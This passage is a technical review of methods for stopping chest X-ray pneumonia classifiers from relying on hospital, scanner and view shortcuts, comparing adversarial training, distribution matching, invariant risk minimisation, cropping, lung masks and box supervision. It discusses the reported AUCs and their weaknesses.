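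In this study, Puli and colleagues used the weights without the penalty because the border is part of the film. A model that has the whole film already has the border, so learning z can't improve its prediction, and the whole film counts as an uncorrelating representation. Weighting fell short in the two-variable example because z was hidden. By the same reasoning, the 2021 pneumonia model did not need the penalty to deal with the border itself. The argument doesn't extend to scanner settings that the border reveals only in part.

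The 2022 study also proves that methods of this kind need some knowledge beyond the training films and their labels. Suppose the films have two features, each of which agrees with the label 90% of the time. One is a sign of disease and the other is a trace of the scanner, but the films and labels would be the same if the roles were reversed. A training method that uses only the films and labels can't distinguish these two cases. Whatever rule it learns, in one of the cases there is a hospital where that rule does no better than chance. The border method adds the claim that the border shows no disease, so it depends on that claim being true.

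Records of the scanner or the patient are often incomplete. Goldstein, Puli and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning Invariant Representations with Missing Data* that a penalty calculated only on patients with a recorded nuisance can make a model look independent of the nuisance when it isn't. They derived corrections and tested them on simulated data, images of digits and intensive-care records, but not on X-rays. On the intensive-care records, the best correction raised test accuracy from 64% to 66%, matching the accuracy with complete records.

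In 2023, members of the group returned to pneumonia on full-size films in the study by Compton and colleagues, which balanced the hospitals by discarding healthy films. Balancing sometimes failed. One possible explanation, from the theory behind NuRD, is that if a network can't identify the hospital perfectly from the film, label and hospital can remain related among films that look alike, as in the two-variable example. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, and the hospital was also hardest to predict from the atelectasis models' internal summaries, with 93% accuracy compared with 99% for other labels.

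Balancing also did harm by discarding data. It lowered worst-group accuracy in 27% of all comparisons, but in only 16% when Compton and colleagues kept the training sets the same size. Weighting discards no films, so it might avoid some of this harm, but they did not test it. They cite earlier work in which weighting and discarding gave similar results after enough tuning. The group's other paper that year, *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), examined the training procedure, rather than the data, as a cause of shortcuts.

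## Other ways to train a model to ignore hospital, scanner and view

Nuisance-randomized distillation uses the border of the film, so developers don't need a record of the scanner or department. But many datasets record the view, the patient's sex or the hospital, and most other methods use such records. Some need a recorded nuisance for every training film, some need only films from several hospitals, and some need neither.

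The methods also require different things of the model, and some of these requirements make it discard medical information when pneumonia really is more common at one hospital.

### Three requirements

Let r be the model's internal summary of a film, or just the model's score for that film. As before, y is the label and z is the nuisance, such as the hospital.

- Independence: p(r | z) = p(r). The summaries have the same distribution at every hospital.
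- Independence given the label: p(r | y, z) = p(r | y). Sick patients have the same distribution of summaries at every hospital, and so do healthy patients.
- One best predictor: p(y | r, z) = p(y | r). The same summary means the same chance of pneumonia at every hospital, so one final layer is best everywhere.

| Method | What happens in training | What developers must record | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
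| Adversarial training | A second network predicts the nuisance, and the classifier changes until it can't | The nuisance or the hospital | Usually independence |
| Distribution matching | A penalty grows with the difference between groups | The nuisance | Independence given the label, or independence after weighting |
| Worst-group training | The group with the highest loss gets priority | The groups or hospitals | The lowest possible loss in the worst group |
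| Invariant risk minimisation | A penalty applies if the final layer is not the best one in each hospital | The hospital | One best predictor |
| Pretraining on films and reports | The network learns to match films with their reports | Neither | None |

### When independence costs accuracy

Suppose that a ward and an outpatient clinic each X-ray 100 patients, and that 40 on the ward and 10 at the clinic have pneumonia. A perfect classifier would report 40 cases on the ward and 10 at the clinic, but a classifier whose predictions are independent of the site has to report the same number at both. If it reports 25 at each, it misses at least 15 cases on the ward and raises at least 15 false alarms at the clinic. Any other number also gives at least 30 errors among the 200 patients, so accuracy can't exceed 85%.

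Requiring a model's predictions to be independent of the hospital, given the label, still allows a perfect classifier. The requirement reduces accuracy only when the X-rays leave some doubt about the diagnosis. Suppose the only sign of pneumonia is a haze, which appears in 60% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals.

| | Ward | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients with haze | 24 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
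| Healthy patients with haze | 12 of 60 | 18 of 90 |
| Chance of pneumonia, given haze | 67% | 25% |

A model that uses the site does best if it reports haze on the ward and ignores it at the clinic. It is right for 72 ward patients and 90 clinic patients, or 81% overall. A model that treats all hazy films alike is right for 150 of the 200 patients (75%), whether or not it reports them. Ignoring the site lowers accuracy by six points. But if the two prevalences were swapped at a new hospital, the first model's accuracy would fall to 69%, while the second model's would stay at 75%.

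The haze also fails the third requirement, because a patient whose film shows it has a 67% chance of pneumonia on the ward but 25% at the clinic. A method that looks for one best predictor can therefore reject a real sign of disease when prevalence differs between sites. Weighting the films so that both sites have the same prevalence avoids this.

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, prove more general results. If the signs of disease can be separated from the effects of the nuisance, the best predictor that is equally accurate under every mix satisfies independence given the label. It violates plain independence whenever the label and the nuisance are related. Their argument about stability starts from the average loss:

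average loss = Σ_y p(y) · Σ_z p(z | y) · L(y, z)

Here L(y, z) is the average loss for patients with label y and nuisance z. If the model's score is independent of z given y, L(y, z) is the same for every z, so a new mix p(z | y) can't change the overall loss. As with nuisance-randomized distillation, this assumes that prevalence stays the same and that films with the same label and nuisance look alike everywhere. This independence also doesn't guarantee a good model, since a model that gives every film the same score satisfies it.

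### Adversarial training against the view

Janizek and colleagues (2020) start from a causal graph in which pneumonia affects the film along two paths. In the first, the disease makes part of the lung paler. In the second, symptoms influence which department treats the patient, the department determines the machine and the view, and the view changes the whole film. The second path depends on how a hospital organises its work, so the researchers tried to remove its influence on the model's score.

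They trained two networks. The classifier was a DenseNet-121 that produced a pneumonia score s from the film x. The adversary was the small network from the score-leakage test, which predicted the view v from s alone. Training went as follows:

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way, then train the adversary for one pass through the data.
2. Keep the classifier fixed and train the adversary for another full pass.
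3. Keep the adversary fixed and update the classifier on one small batch of films, so as to lower −log p(y | x) + λ · log p(v | s).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The first term in step 3 is the ordinary loss. The second term is −0.11 when the adversary gives the true view a probability of 90%, and −0.69 when it gives 50%, so the classifier's total loss is lower when the view is harder to predict from the score. The researchers set λ to 1.

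This imposes plain independence, which reduces performance the most of the three requirements when prevalence differs. The unavoidable loss should be small here, because pneumonia labels were only 1.8 percentage points more common on PA films than on AP films.

The researchers trained on CheXpert and tested on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They also tried three simpler corrections. These are the average AUCs for pneumonia over three runs:

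| Training method | CheXpert (internal) | MIMIC-CXR (external) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View as an extra input, set to its average for testing | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Deleting AP films until prevalence matched | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Weighting films by view and label | 0.685 | 0.648 |

After adversarial training, a network could no longer predict the view from the score better than chance. The external AUC rose by 0.036, more than the standard deviation of 0.016 between runs of ordinary training. The same software labelled both datasets, so different labelling rules are unlikely to explain the result.

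MIMIC-CXR did not include view labels at the time, so the researchers couldn't check how view and pneumonia were related there. Instead, they built four CheXpert training sets of 20,000 films, half AP and half PA, with an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%. When prevalence was equal in both views, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.651 on MIMIC-CXR. When it was 2, 10 and 100 times as high in one view, the AUC fell to 0.624, 0.585 and 0.575. The drop supports the explanation that the link between view and label harms transfer.

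The poor result for weighting is puzzling. With the published prevalences, the weights for pneumonia films would be about 0.6 for PA and 1.15 for AP, and those for healthy films would be close to 1. Such mild weights should hardly reduce the internal AUC, yet it fell by 0.106. The drop may come from how the researchers sampled the films or tuned the model. Deleting films has a more obvious drawback, since it removed 77,117 AP films.

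The result also depends on the choice of nuisance variable. When the researchers made the score independent of age instead of view, the external AUC was 0.695, slightly lower than with ordinary training. They hadn't expected a gain, because they doubted that the relation between age and pneumonia changes much between hospitals.

As with nuisance-randomized distillation, success here doesn't show that the score rests on the lungs.

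### Learning features shared by several datasets

Developers who don't know which feature causes the trouble can have the adversary predict the dataset. Ghimire, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Feature Representation to Improve Generalization across Chest X-ray Datasets*, did this with CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, NIH films and a small collection from Deccan Hospital in India. Their adversary received the classifier's internal summary instead of its score. The classifier's training lowered

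disease loss − λ · dataset loss

while the adversary's training lowered the dataset loss. They trained on three collections, tested on the fourth, and repeated this for each collection. A film counted as positive if it was labelled with pneumonia or consolidation.

| Dataset left out | Positive test films in it | Ordinary training, internal and external AUC | Adversarial training, internal and external AUC |
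|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 1,686 | 0.74, 0.65 | 0.74, 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 23,478 | 0.80, 0.64 | 0.80, 0.64 |
| NIH | 363 | 0.82, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| Deccan Hospital | 12 | 0.73, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.70 |

The external AUC rose in three of the four tests, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The Deccan test has only 12 positive films, so its result could easily be off by 0.1 or more in either direction. The study gives no error bars for the others. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert supply more than 95% of the internal test films in each of the last two rows, yet ordinary training scored 0.82 in one and 0.73 in the other. The researchers repeated films from small datasets during training, which may explain part of this gap. Still, a difference of 0.09 between such similar tests makes gains of 0.03 to 0.05 hard to trust.

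Part of the fall from 0.82 to 0.71 in the NIH row may not reflect a weaker ability to detect pneumonia. In the published counts, 63% of the MIMIC-CXR films are positive, compared with 11% of the CheXpert films. A rule that used only the dataset would have an AUC of about 0.72 on the pooled internal test. The ordinarily trained model may therefore have reached 0.82 partly by recognising the dataset, as in the combined test by Zech and colleagues. But plain independence is especially harmful to accuracy when prevalence differs this much, so the adversary may also have removed signs of disease. Internal AUCs for each dataset would show which happened.

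### Matching distributions with a recorded nuisance

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use a formula instead of a second network. An auxiliary label is a recorded nuisance that developers have during training but may not have later. The formula, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the internal summaries of two groups, such as men and women:

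MMD² = (average similarity within group 0) + (average similarity within group 1) − 2 · (average similarity between the groups)

The similarity of two summaries is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. If both groups have the same distribution of summaries, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. Training then lowers

Σ u · (loss for the film) + α · MMD², with u = p(y) · p(z) / p(y, z)

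The weights u are the same as in nuisance-randomized distillation, and the MMD also uses them. In the weighted data the nuisance and the label are unrelated, so requiring independence there no longer conflicts with real differences in prevalence. To choose α, the researchers discarded every setting whose MMD on held-out films differed significantly from zero, then picked the most accurate of the rest.

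They tested the method on pneumonia in CheXpert films, with sex as the nuisance variable. They left out many healthy women so that being female predicted pneumonia in the training data. The table shows AUCs averaged over five runs, on films with the training mix of sex and pneumonia and on films in which the two were unrelated.

| Training method | Training mix | Sex unrelated to pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
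| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| MMD without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| MMD within each label | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| MMD with weights | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination did best on the changed mix, but the comparison with ordinary training probably exaggerates the gain. Ordinary training should do very well on the training mix, where it can use the shortcut, but it reached only 0.71 there. In a similar experiment published by Makar and D'Amour in 2022, ordinary training was the best method on the training mix. The gain of 0.06 over weights alone is a fairer estimate of what the penalty adds.

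Matching within each label imposes independence given the label directly, so in theory it should do as well. Makar and D'Amour attribute its worse performance to small training batches, because the penalty has to compare men and women within each label. In their data, a batch of 64 films would contain about 19 with pneumonia, only two of them from men, and two films give a very poor estimate of a distribution. They recommend comparing the penalty on training and validation films, and switching to the weighted version if the two values differ a lot.

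They also trained a model to satisfy the independence condition without weights. It learned to use sex in the opposite direction, because it had to cancel a real difference in prevalence between the two groups.

Both studies created the link between sex and pneumonia by selecting films, and excluded patients with other lung findings. A hospital affects a film in more ways than sex does, and developers rarely have only two groups. With four hospitals, the penalty needs six pairwise comparisons.

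### Worst-group training and invariant risk minimisation

With films from several hospitals, let L_e be the average loss at hospital e. Ordinary training minimises the average over all films, so a large hospital can outweigh a small one. Worst-group training (group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO) looks for the model f with the smallest

max over e of L_e(f)

It needs no assumption about what differs between the hospitals, but it protects only against mixtures of the hospitals or groups in the training data.

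Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for an internal summary r and one final layer w that is the best possible layer for r at every hospital. At the best w, a small change in w no longer lowers the loss, so the slope of the loss is zero. The practical version therefore minimises

Σ_e [ L_e + λ · (slope of L_e with respect to w)² ]

Risk extrapolation (REx) instead penalises the variance of the losses L_e across hospitals. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, propose a third version, derivative invariant risk minimisation (DIRM), which penalises the variance of the slopes. They argue that unrecorded causes of disease can give the right predictor a nonzero slope, but that under their assumptions this slope is the same at every hospital.

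They compared these methods on pneumonia films from NIH and from Guangzhou. NIH supplied 90% of the pneumonia films in one training set, 80% in the other and 10% in the test set, and Guangzhou supplied the rest. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.6% | 52.7% |
| Worst-group training | 91.2% | 53.0% |
| Adversarial training against the training set | 91.3% | 57.7% |
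| REx | 87.6% | 57.7% |
| IRM | 89.3% | 58.6% |
| DIRM | 84.4% | 63.1% |

Worst-group training barely helped, because NIH films predict pneumonia in both training sets and so in every mixture of them. Getting from the training sets' 90% and 80% to the test set's 10% would require a weight of −7 on the first training set and 8 on the second. The theory behind DIRM allows such negative weights, which extrapolate the difference between the training sets. DIRM therefore works only if the new hospital differs from the training sets in the same direction as they differ from each other.

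The 10-point gain depends on the reversed test mix, as did the gain from nuisance-randomized distillation. Suppose the healthy films had the opposite split, the two training sets were equally large, and training accuracy would hold for new films. Then a model trained the ordinary way would be right on 99% of the films that follow the training pattern and 48% of those that break it, compared with 89% and 60% for DIRM. On an equal mix, ordinary training would reach 73% accuracy and DIRM 74%.

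Hospital is also confounded with age in this design. The Guangzhou patients are children aged 1 to 5, while most NIH patients are adults. A small child's chest looks different from an adult's throughout the image, so a network can separate the two sources without using scanner traces. The experiment can't show whether a method removed scanner traces, signs of age or both, and age is medically relevant to pneumonia. It is therefore weak evidence about moving a model from one adult hospital to another. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) note in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* that Bellot and van der Schaar's training and test data have overlapping sources, so the experiment tests a change in the mix of sources rather than a new hospital.

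### Causal and counterfactual training

Newer methods try to split the internal summary into signs of disease and everything else. Carloni, Tsaftaris and Colantonio (2024), in *CROCODILE*, train one branch of a network to predict disease and another to predict the dataset. Each branch gives every part of the film an attention weight A for its "causal" features and 1 − A for its "spurious" ones. The loss for the disease branch has three parts:

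- The causal features have to predict the disease.
- The spurious features have to give every disease the same probability.
- The causal features have to predict the disease even after the program adds spurious features from other films.

Further loss terms link the two branches, so that features that identify the dataset are treated as spurious for the disease. Another term encodes medical knowledge about which findings cause others. Developers have to set 12 loss weights in total.

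The researchers trained on NIH, CheXpert and PadChest films and tested on MIMIC-CXR. These are the AUCs for pneumonia:

| Model | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 0.678 | 0.536 |
| Earlier causal method, without the dataset branch or medical knowledge | 0.781 | 0.640 |
| CROCODILE | 0.776 | 0.650 |

CROCODILE beat the ordinary network, a ResNet50, by 0.11 at the new hospital and by 0.10 internally, so most of the gain seems to come from a better classifier rather than less reliance on shortcuts. The dataset branch and the medical knowledge together added only 0.01, and the results have no error bars. Janizek and colleagues' ordinary DenseNet, trained on CheXpert alone, had reached 0.703 on MIMIC-CXR. The two studies selected and labelled films differently, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but the ResNet50 was clearly a weak baseline.

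*DARC* (2026) deals with visible objects. Its dataset, CheXconf, has outlines of 40,213 markers, pacemakers, tubes, electrodes and other objects on 10,000 NIH films. One part of the network uses predicted outlines of such objects to adjust the summary of the whole film. Another part looks at small patches around six anatomical landmarks, to estimate what the model would predict if a second disease were absent. The final score adds the two estimates:

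score = p(y | film as it is) + λ · p(y | film without the second disease)

The derivation assumes that the features of two diseases on one film combine roughly by addition and subtraction. This assumption may not hold for pneumonia and edema, which can cover the same part of the lung.

DARC's AUC on NIH films, averaged over 14 findings, was 0.857, compared with 0.834 when the two causal loss terms were switched off. Pasting surgical wires, catheters or markers onto healthy films moved an ordinary model's summaries towards those of diseased films, but didn't move DARC's. This is evidence that DARC doesn't rely on those objects, but it doesn't extend to scanner grain, which has no outline. Developers may also find the outlines useful without the method, for comparing films with and without a given object.

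Developers can also add artificial films to the training set. In *Causal and Active Learning-Based Counterfactual Chest X-ray Generation*, Zhu, Mohr and colleagues (2026) combine a causal model with expert feedback to generate altered films, and report that these improve diagnostic accuracy. But the gain at other hospitals can be small, as the RoentMod study found.

### Ordinary training and large pretrained models as rivals

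Several of the studies above compare a carefully tuned new method with a weak ordinary model. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues ran eight methods, including ordinary training, worst-group training, IRM and REx, under the same conditions on chest X-rays from four sites. None of the other seven consistently did significantly better than ordinary training. On intensive-care records, some did slightly better, but only when the researchers had added a strong misleading correlation.

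This is consistent with the small or uncertain gains in the pneumonia studies, though it doesn't cover the newer causal methods. It also doesn't contradict the large gains on reversed mixes, where the shortcut is much stronger than it is between most real hospitals.

Tuning can make a method look better than ordinary training when it isn't. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on colored digits in which most of the gains disappeared once researchers stopped using the test data to choose settings. They therefore chose their own settings using either held-out films from the training sites or a separate validation site. A developer with enough hospitals should keep one for tuning and another for the final test, and tune ordinary training as thoroughly as the method it is compared with.

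Large-scale pretraining is another option. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) marked MIMIC-CXR films with symbols that usually matched the labels. They trained one network on the labels and another to match films with their radiology reports, then trained both further on a small set of clean CheXpert films. They tested the networks on five findings, none of which was pneumonia.

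| First stage of training, on films with symbols | Clean films | Helpful symbols | Misleading symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| On labels | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| On reports | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The reports didn't mention the symbols, which probably explains why the second network relied on them less. Training on clean films did not stop the first network from relying on the symbols. But when the researchers used no symbols at all, the network pretrained on reports did worse, with an average AUC on clean films of 0.812, compared with 0.867 for the one trained on labels.

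Larger models have since done better. On PadChest, Ark+ outperformed an ordinary NIH model by far more than the 0.036 gained from adversarial training against view. The comparison isn't controlled, because Ark+ also differs in size and training data. But a developer who compares a correction method only with a small network from 2018 may overlook a larger model that works better.

### Whether to discard the information at all

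Some researchers question whether removing such information is beneficial. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift* applied five correction methods to models for four diseases, with demographic traits as the possible shortcuts, and tested them at five external hospitals. The methods could close performance gaps between groups of patients on the original dataset, but the improvement often didn't carry over to the other hospitals. Making the models fairer also worsened other measures.

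Keeping information such as the view makes the most sense when a hospital trains a model for its own use. If patients with portable films are more likely to have pneumonia there, and this stays true over time, ignoring the view makes the predictions worse. Age may be worth keeping even in a model for many hospitals, since it is a risk factor everywhere.

One argument for discarding information about the hospital, scanner and view is that its relation to pneumonia can change without warning, for example when a department buys new machines or moves its patients. The relation can also differ between hospitals. At Stanford, the link between view and pneumonia is the reverse of the usual one. Another argument is that the doctor already knows when a patient is in intensive care, and may count that fact twice if the score includes it too.

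The two sides partly disagree about where the information should enter. A developer can train the image model to satisfy independence given the label, and the hospital can then adjust its predictions to the local prevalence. In the haze example, this would restore all six lost points, and the hospital could update the adjustment without retraining the model. But the adjustment can use only recorded information, such as the ward or the view, so it can't recover an unrecorded feature that the model has learned to ignore.

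## Restricting the model to the lungs by cropping, masking or guided attention

Developers can make it hard for the model to use anything outside the lungs, instead of correcting for a nuisance variable such as the hospital or the view. They can crop or mask out the rest of the image, or keep it and train the model to ignore it.

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves | What it may cut away |
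|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed central crop | Corner markers, printed text, part of the shoulders | Tubes and wires over the chest, scanner grain, contrast | The edges of the lungs in large or off-center patients |
| Lung box | The same, and differences in framing | The same, and the heart | Any lung that the segmentation program missed |
| Lung mask | Everything outside the outline | Grain, contrast, drains that cross the lungs, the shape of the outline | Fluid around the lung, pneumonia behind the heart or diaphragm |
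| Training on radiologists' boxes | Nothing | The whole film | Nothing, but disease without a box counts as healthy |
| Penalty on attention outside a region | Nothing | The whole film | Nothing, but the model may stop using real signs outside the region |

### Fixed crops and lung boxes

A fixed crop needs no segmentation program. Keeping the central 80% of the width and height removes 36% of the image, including most markers and text. But cutting off the border gained Puli and colleagues only two percentage points of accuracy on test data that reversed the training link between hospital and pneumonia.

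Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on films from PadChest and NIH. In the training films, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest, and in the test films 90% came from NIH. For some networks, they shuffled all the pixels outside a circle in each training film. These networks had an average AUC of 0.77 on unshuffled test films, compared with 0.70 for ordinary training, though results varied widely between runs. Ordinary training reached 0.93 when hospital and diagnosis were not linked, so shuffling recovered only about 30% of the loss.

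The heat maps of these networks put even more weight on the shoulders than those of the ordinary networks. These networks probably had not learned to ignore shoulders because their training films showed none. Developers who crop the training films should therefore crop films the same way when the model is in use.

For a lung box, a segmentation program outlines the lungs, and the developers keep the rectangle around the outline. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, did this before training networks to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia. These are the AUCs:

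| Source of COVID-19 films | Source of other pneumonia films | New films from the same sources | Films from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | NIH, USA | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia region, Spain | PadChest, Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

A perfect score is implausible for two kinds of pneumonia that can look alike, and 0.38 is worse than guessing. The networks had evidently learned to identify the source from the image inside the lung box. Taking both classes from one region helped, but each class still had its own source. The study did not train networks on uncropped films from the same pairs of sources, so it doesn't show whether cropping to the box reduced the problem. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* is more favorable to segmentation, but it also suggests that database bias still had a marginal influence after segmentation.

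Ben Ahmed and colleagues excluded X-rays when the lung mask was blank or the cropped image was less than half the size of the original. A hospital can't exclude patients because segmentation failed, so developers who rely on a segmentation program have to decide how to handle those X-rays and count them in the test results.

### Why the scanner's signature survives

A scanner and its software affect every pixel, including those over the lungs. A simple model of a film is

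pixel value = gain × (absorption by the tissue) + offset + grain

An X-ray's gain, offset and noise level depend on the machine that took it. Cropping the image to the lungs doesn't change the remaining pixels, and a network can identify the machine from surprisingly few of them.

Suppose the grain has a standard deviation of 2.0 gray levels on one machine and 2.2 on another. With N independent pixels, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is about 2 / √(2N). For a square of 128 by 128 pixels it is 0.011, so a difference of 0.2 is easy to detect. For a square of 8 by 8 pixels it is 0.18, so the two machines are hard to tell apart. This is only an illustration, because real lungs have their own texture and neighboring pixels are not independent. But it fits Compton and colleagues' finding that networks identified the dataset much more reliably from a central square of 128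 by 128 pixels than from one of 8 by 8.

Rescaling each film to the same average brightness and contrast removes much of the difference in gain and offset, but not differences in grain or sharpening. Patients' bodies also differ between hospitals, and cropping can't remove differences in the lungs themselves.

Developers can check whether restricted films still reveal their hospital by training a network to identify it from them. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) applied this test to films cropped to the lungs, to images of only the lungs and heart, and to only the contours of 14 structures. If the hospital is still easy to recognise, developers need a method that directly targets the features that identify it. For example, Robinson, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, add a penalty for learning features that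 reveal the source of the film.

### Tight and loose lung masks

Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) measured what a mask costs. They adapted MedSAM, a general program for outlining structures in medical images, to chest X-rays with 292 films and lung outlines from a hospital in Indonesia. They then used it to outline the lungs on 10,486 NIH films. After trimming each outline by 5 pixels to remove stray specks, they widened it by 15 pixels for a tight mask or by 50 for a loose one, and blacked out the rest. They trained two network designs to detect five findings, each on five random splits of the films. These are the AUCs for pneumonia, with standard deviations:

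| Films for training and testing | DenseNet-121 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.706 ± 0.007 | 0.711 ± 0.011 |
| Loose mask | 0.698 ± 0.015 | 0.709 ± 0.006 |
| Tight mask | 0.682 ± 0.009 | 0.694 ± 0.010 |

The tight mask lowered the AUC by about 0.02 for both designs, while the loose mask made little difference. Miao and colleagues think the tight mask removes useful context, such as the area where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs.

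Alternatively, the tight mask may have removed shortcuts. All the films came from NIH, so a marker or a tube that helped a network in the training films could also help it in the test films. The researchers also split the data by film instead of by patient. They argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between masks, because every network had the same splits. But a full film shows more of the shoulders and spine, which might help a network recognize a patient from the training films, so the split may favor full films. The study didn't test the networks at another hospital, which is the only way to tell whether the mask removed evidence or shortcuts.

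The loose mask did improve one result. ResNet50's AUC for distinguishing films with no finding from all others rose from 0.772 to 0.791, a statistically significant increase. DenseNet-121's fell slightly, from 0.777 to 0.773, so the benefit isn't dependable.

In Sourget and colleagues' external test, networks trained on films masked to show only the lungs did worse on pneumonia than networks trained on full films. However, the test films were not masked, which put the lung-only networks at a disadvantage.

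### Training on radiologists' boxes

Boxes around the disease give the network more information than a lung outline, which is the same whether or not the patient is ill. For *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) collected 34,501 films on which radiologists had labelled nine diseases and drawn boxes around them. They trained one network, a DenseNet-121, on the labels alone and another, CheXDet, to find the boxes. CheXDet proposes rectangles on the film and scores each one for every disease. The highest pneumonia score among the rectangles becomes the film's pneumonia score.

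If most films with pneumonia have an "R" marker in the corner, a network trained only on labels for the whole film can lower its loss by using the letter. A network trained on boxes drawn around the pneumonia gets the same film as an example of pneumonia inside the box and of no pneumonia everywhere else, including the corner. Scanner grain also becomes less useful, because it covers the diseased patch and the healthy lung beside it equally. It can still help if one machine's films have more boxes, because any rectangle with that machine's grain is then more likely to contain disease.

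The two networks performed about equally well on new films from the original source. On PadChest, the AUC for pneumonia was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.84) with boxes and 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) without them. The gain was much larger for fractures, where the AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.78. Boxes significantly improved the results for four of the nine diseases on PadChest and for all three that the researchers could test on a set of NIH films.

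When Luo and colleagues added 179,919 CheXpert films with software labels to the label-only network's training data, its AUC for pneumonia on PadChest fell to 0.77. CheXDet, trained with boxes on only 5,763 films, reached 0.80, about the same as the label-only network trained on five times as many films.

The boxes may not explain all of CheXDet's improvement over the other network, because CheXDet also had a different design and used films of 768 by 768 pixels rather than 512 by 512. Higher resolution should help most with small findings such as fractures and nodules, where the gains were largest. A fairer test would train CheXDet's image network on labels alone at the same resolution. CheXDet also did worse on external films than on internal ones, and Luo and colleagues believe it still used shortcuts to some degree.

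### Penalising attention outside a region

Developers can keep an ordinary classifier and add a term to its loss that discourages it from using the area outside a region. Viviano and colleagues compared several such terms:

- Activation difference (ActDiff) compares the network's internal summaries of the full film and of a copy with the pixels outside the region shuffled. The penalty is λ · ‖r(full film) − r(shuffled copy)‖, the distance between the two summaries, so the network does best if the outside has no effect on its summary.
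- The adversarial version trains a second network to tell the two kinds of summary apart, and the classifier to prevent this.
- GradMask calculates how much a small change in each pixel would change the difference between the scores for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". It penalises these gradients outside the region.
- Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) does the same with the sum of the two log probabilities.

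The researchers tested the methods on pneumonia films from the Radiological Society of North America's dataset, using the radiologists' boxes as the region. In the 2,696 training films, 90% of the patients with pneumonia had one view, AP or PA, and in the test films 90% had the other. They also trained and tested every method on films without this link between view and pneumonia. The last column of the table shows the intersection over union of the gradient maps and the boxes on the films with the reversed link.

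| Training method | AUC, link reversed | AUC, no link | Overlap with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Training on shuffled copies only | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.11 |

If the healthy films had the opposite split, a rule that used only the view would have an AUC of 0.10 on the reversed test films. The ordinary network's AUC was 0.20, which was not much better. ActDiff raised it to 0.68, although its maps overlapped with the boxes slightly less than the ordinary network's did. GradMask had the best maps, but its AUC was no better than guessing. Across all their X-ray runs, the researchers found no clear relation between better maps and better accuracy.

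When view and pneumonia were not linked, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60, and training on shuffled copies gave an AUC of only 0.50. One possible reason for the second result is that only films with pneumonia have boxes. If the program shuffled sick and healthy films differently, a network could learn to recognise the shuffling instead of the disease. Lung outlines avoid this problem because they can be drawn on both sick and healthy films.

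The results on the reversed films are probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose their settings and when to stop training using validation films with the same reversed link as the test films. A developer rarely has such films from the hospital where the model will be used. ActDiff also did better with the reversed link than with no link, which is odd because a network that ignored the view should do equally well in both cases. Choosing settings on reversed films may have favored networks that used the view in the opposite direction.

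### How boxes can help when better maps don't

Luo and colleagues found that training with boxes improved both external accuracy and localisation, and conclude that CheXDet was more accurate because it used the right areas. Viviano and colleagues doubt that accuracy and localisation go together, and Luo and colleagues' own figures for each disease support that doubt. The localisation score in the table rewards boxes that match the radiologist's and penalises false ones.

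| Finding | Localisation on NIH films, labels only | Localisation, with boxes | AUC on PadChest, labels only | AUC, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Mass | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Nodule | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

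Localisation improved most for an enlarged heart, where the AUC didn't change, and not at all for nodules, where the AUC rose most. The table can't show what either network used, because its columns come from different hospitals and the label-only network's boxes came from Grad-CAM, which draws boxes poorly. But nothing in the table suggests that better localisation caused the better AUC.

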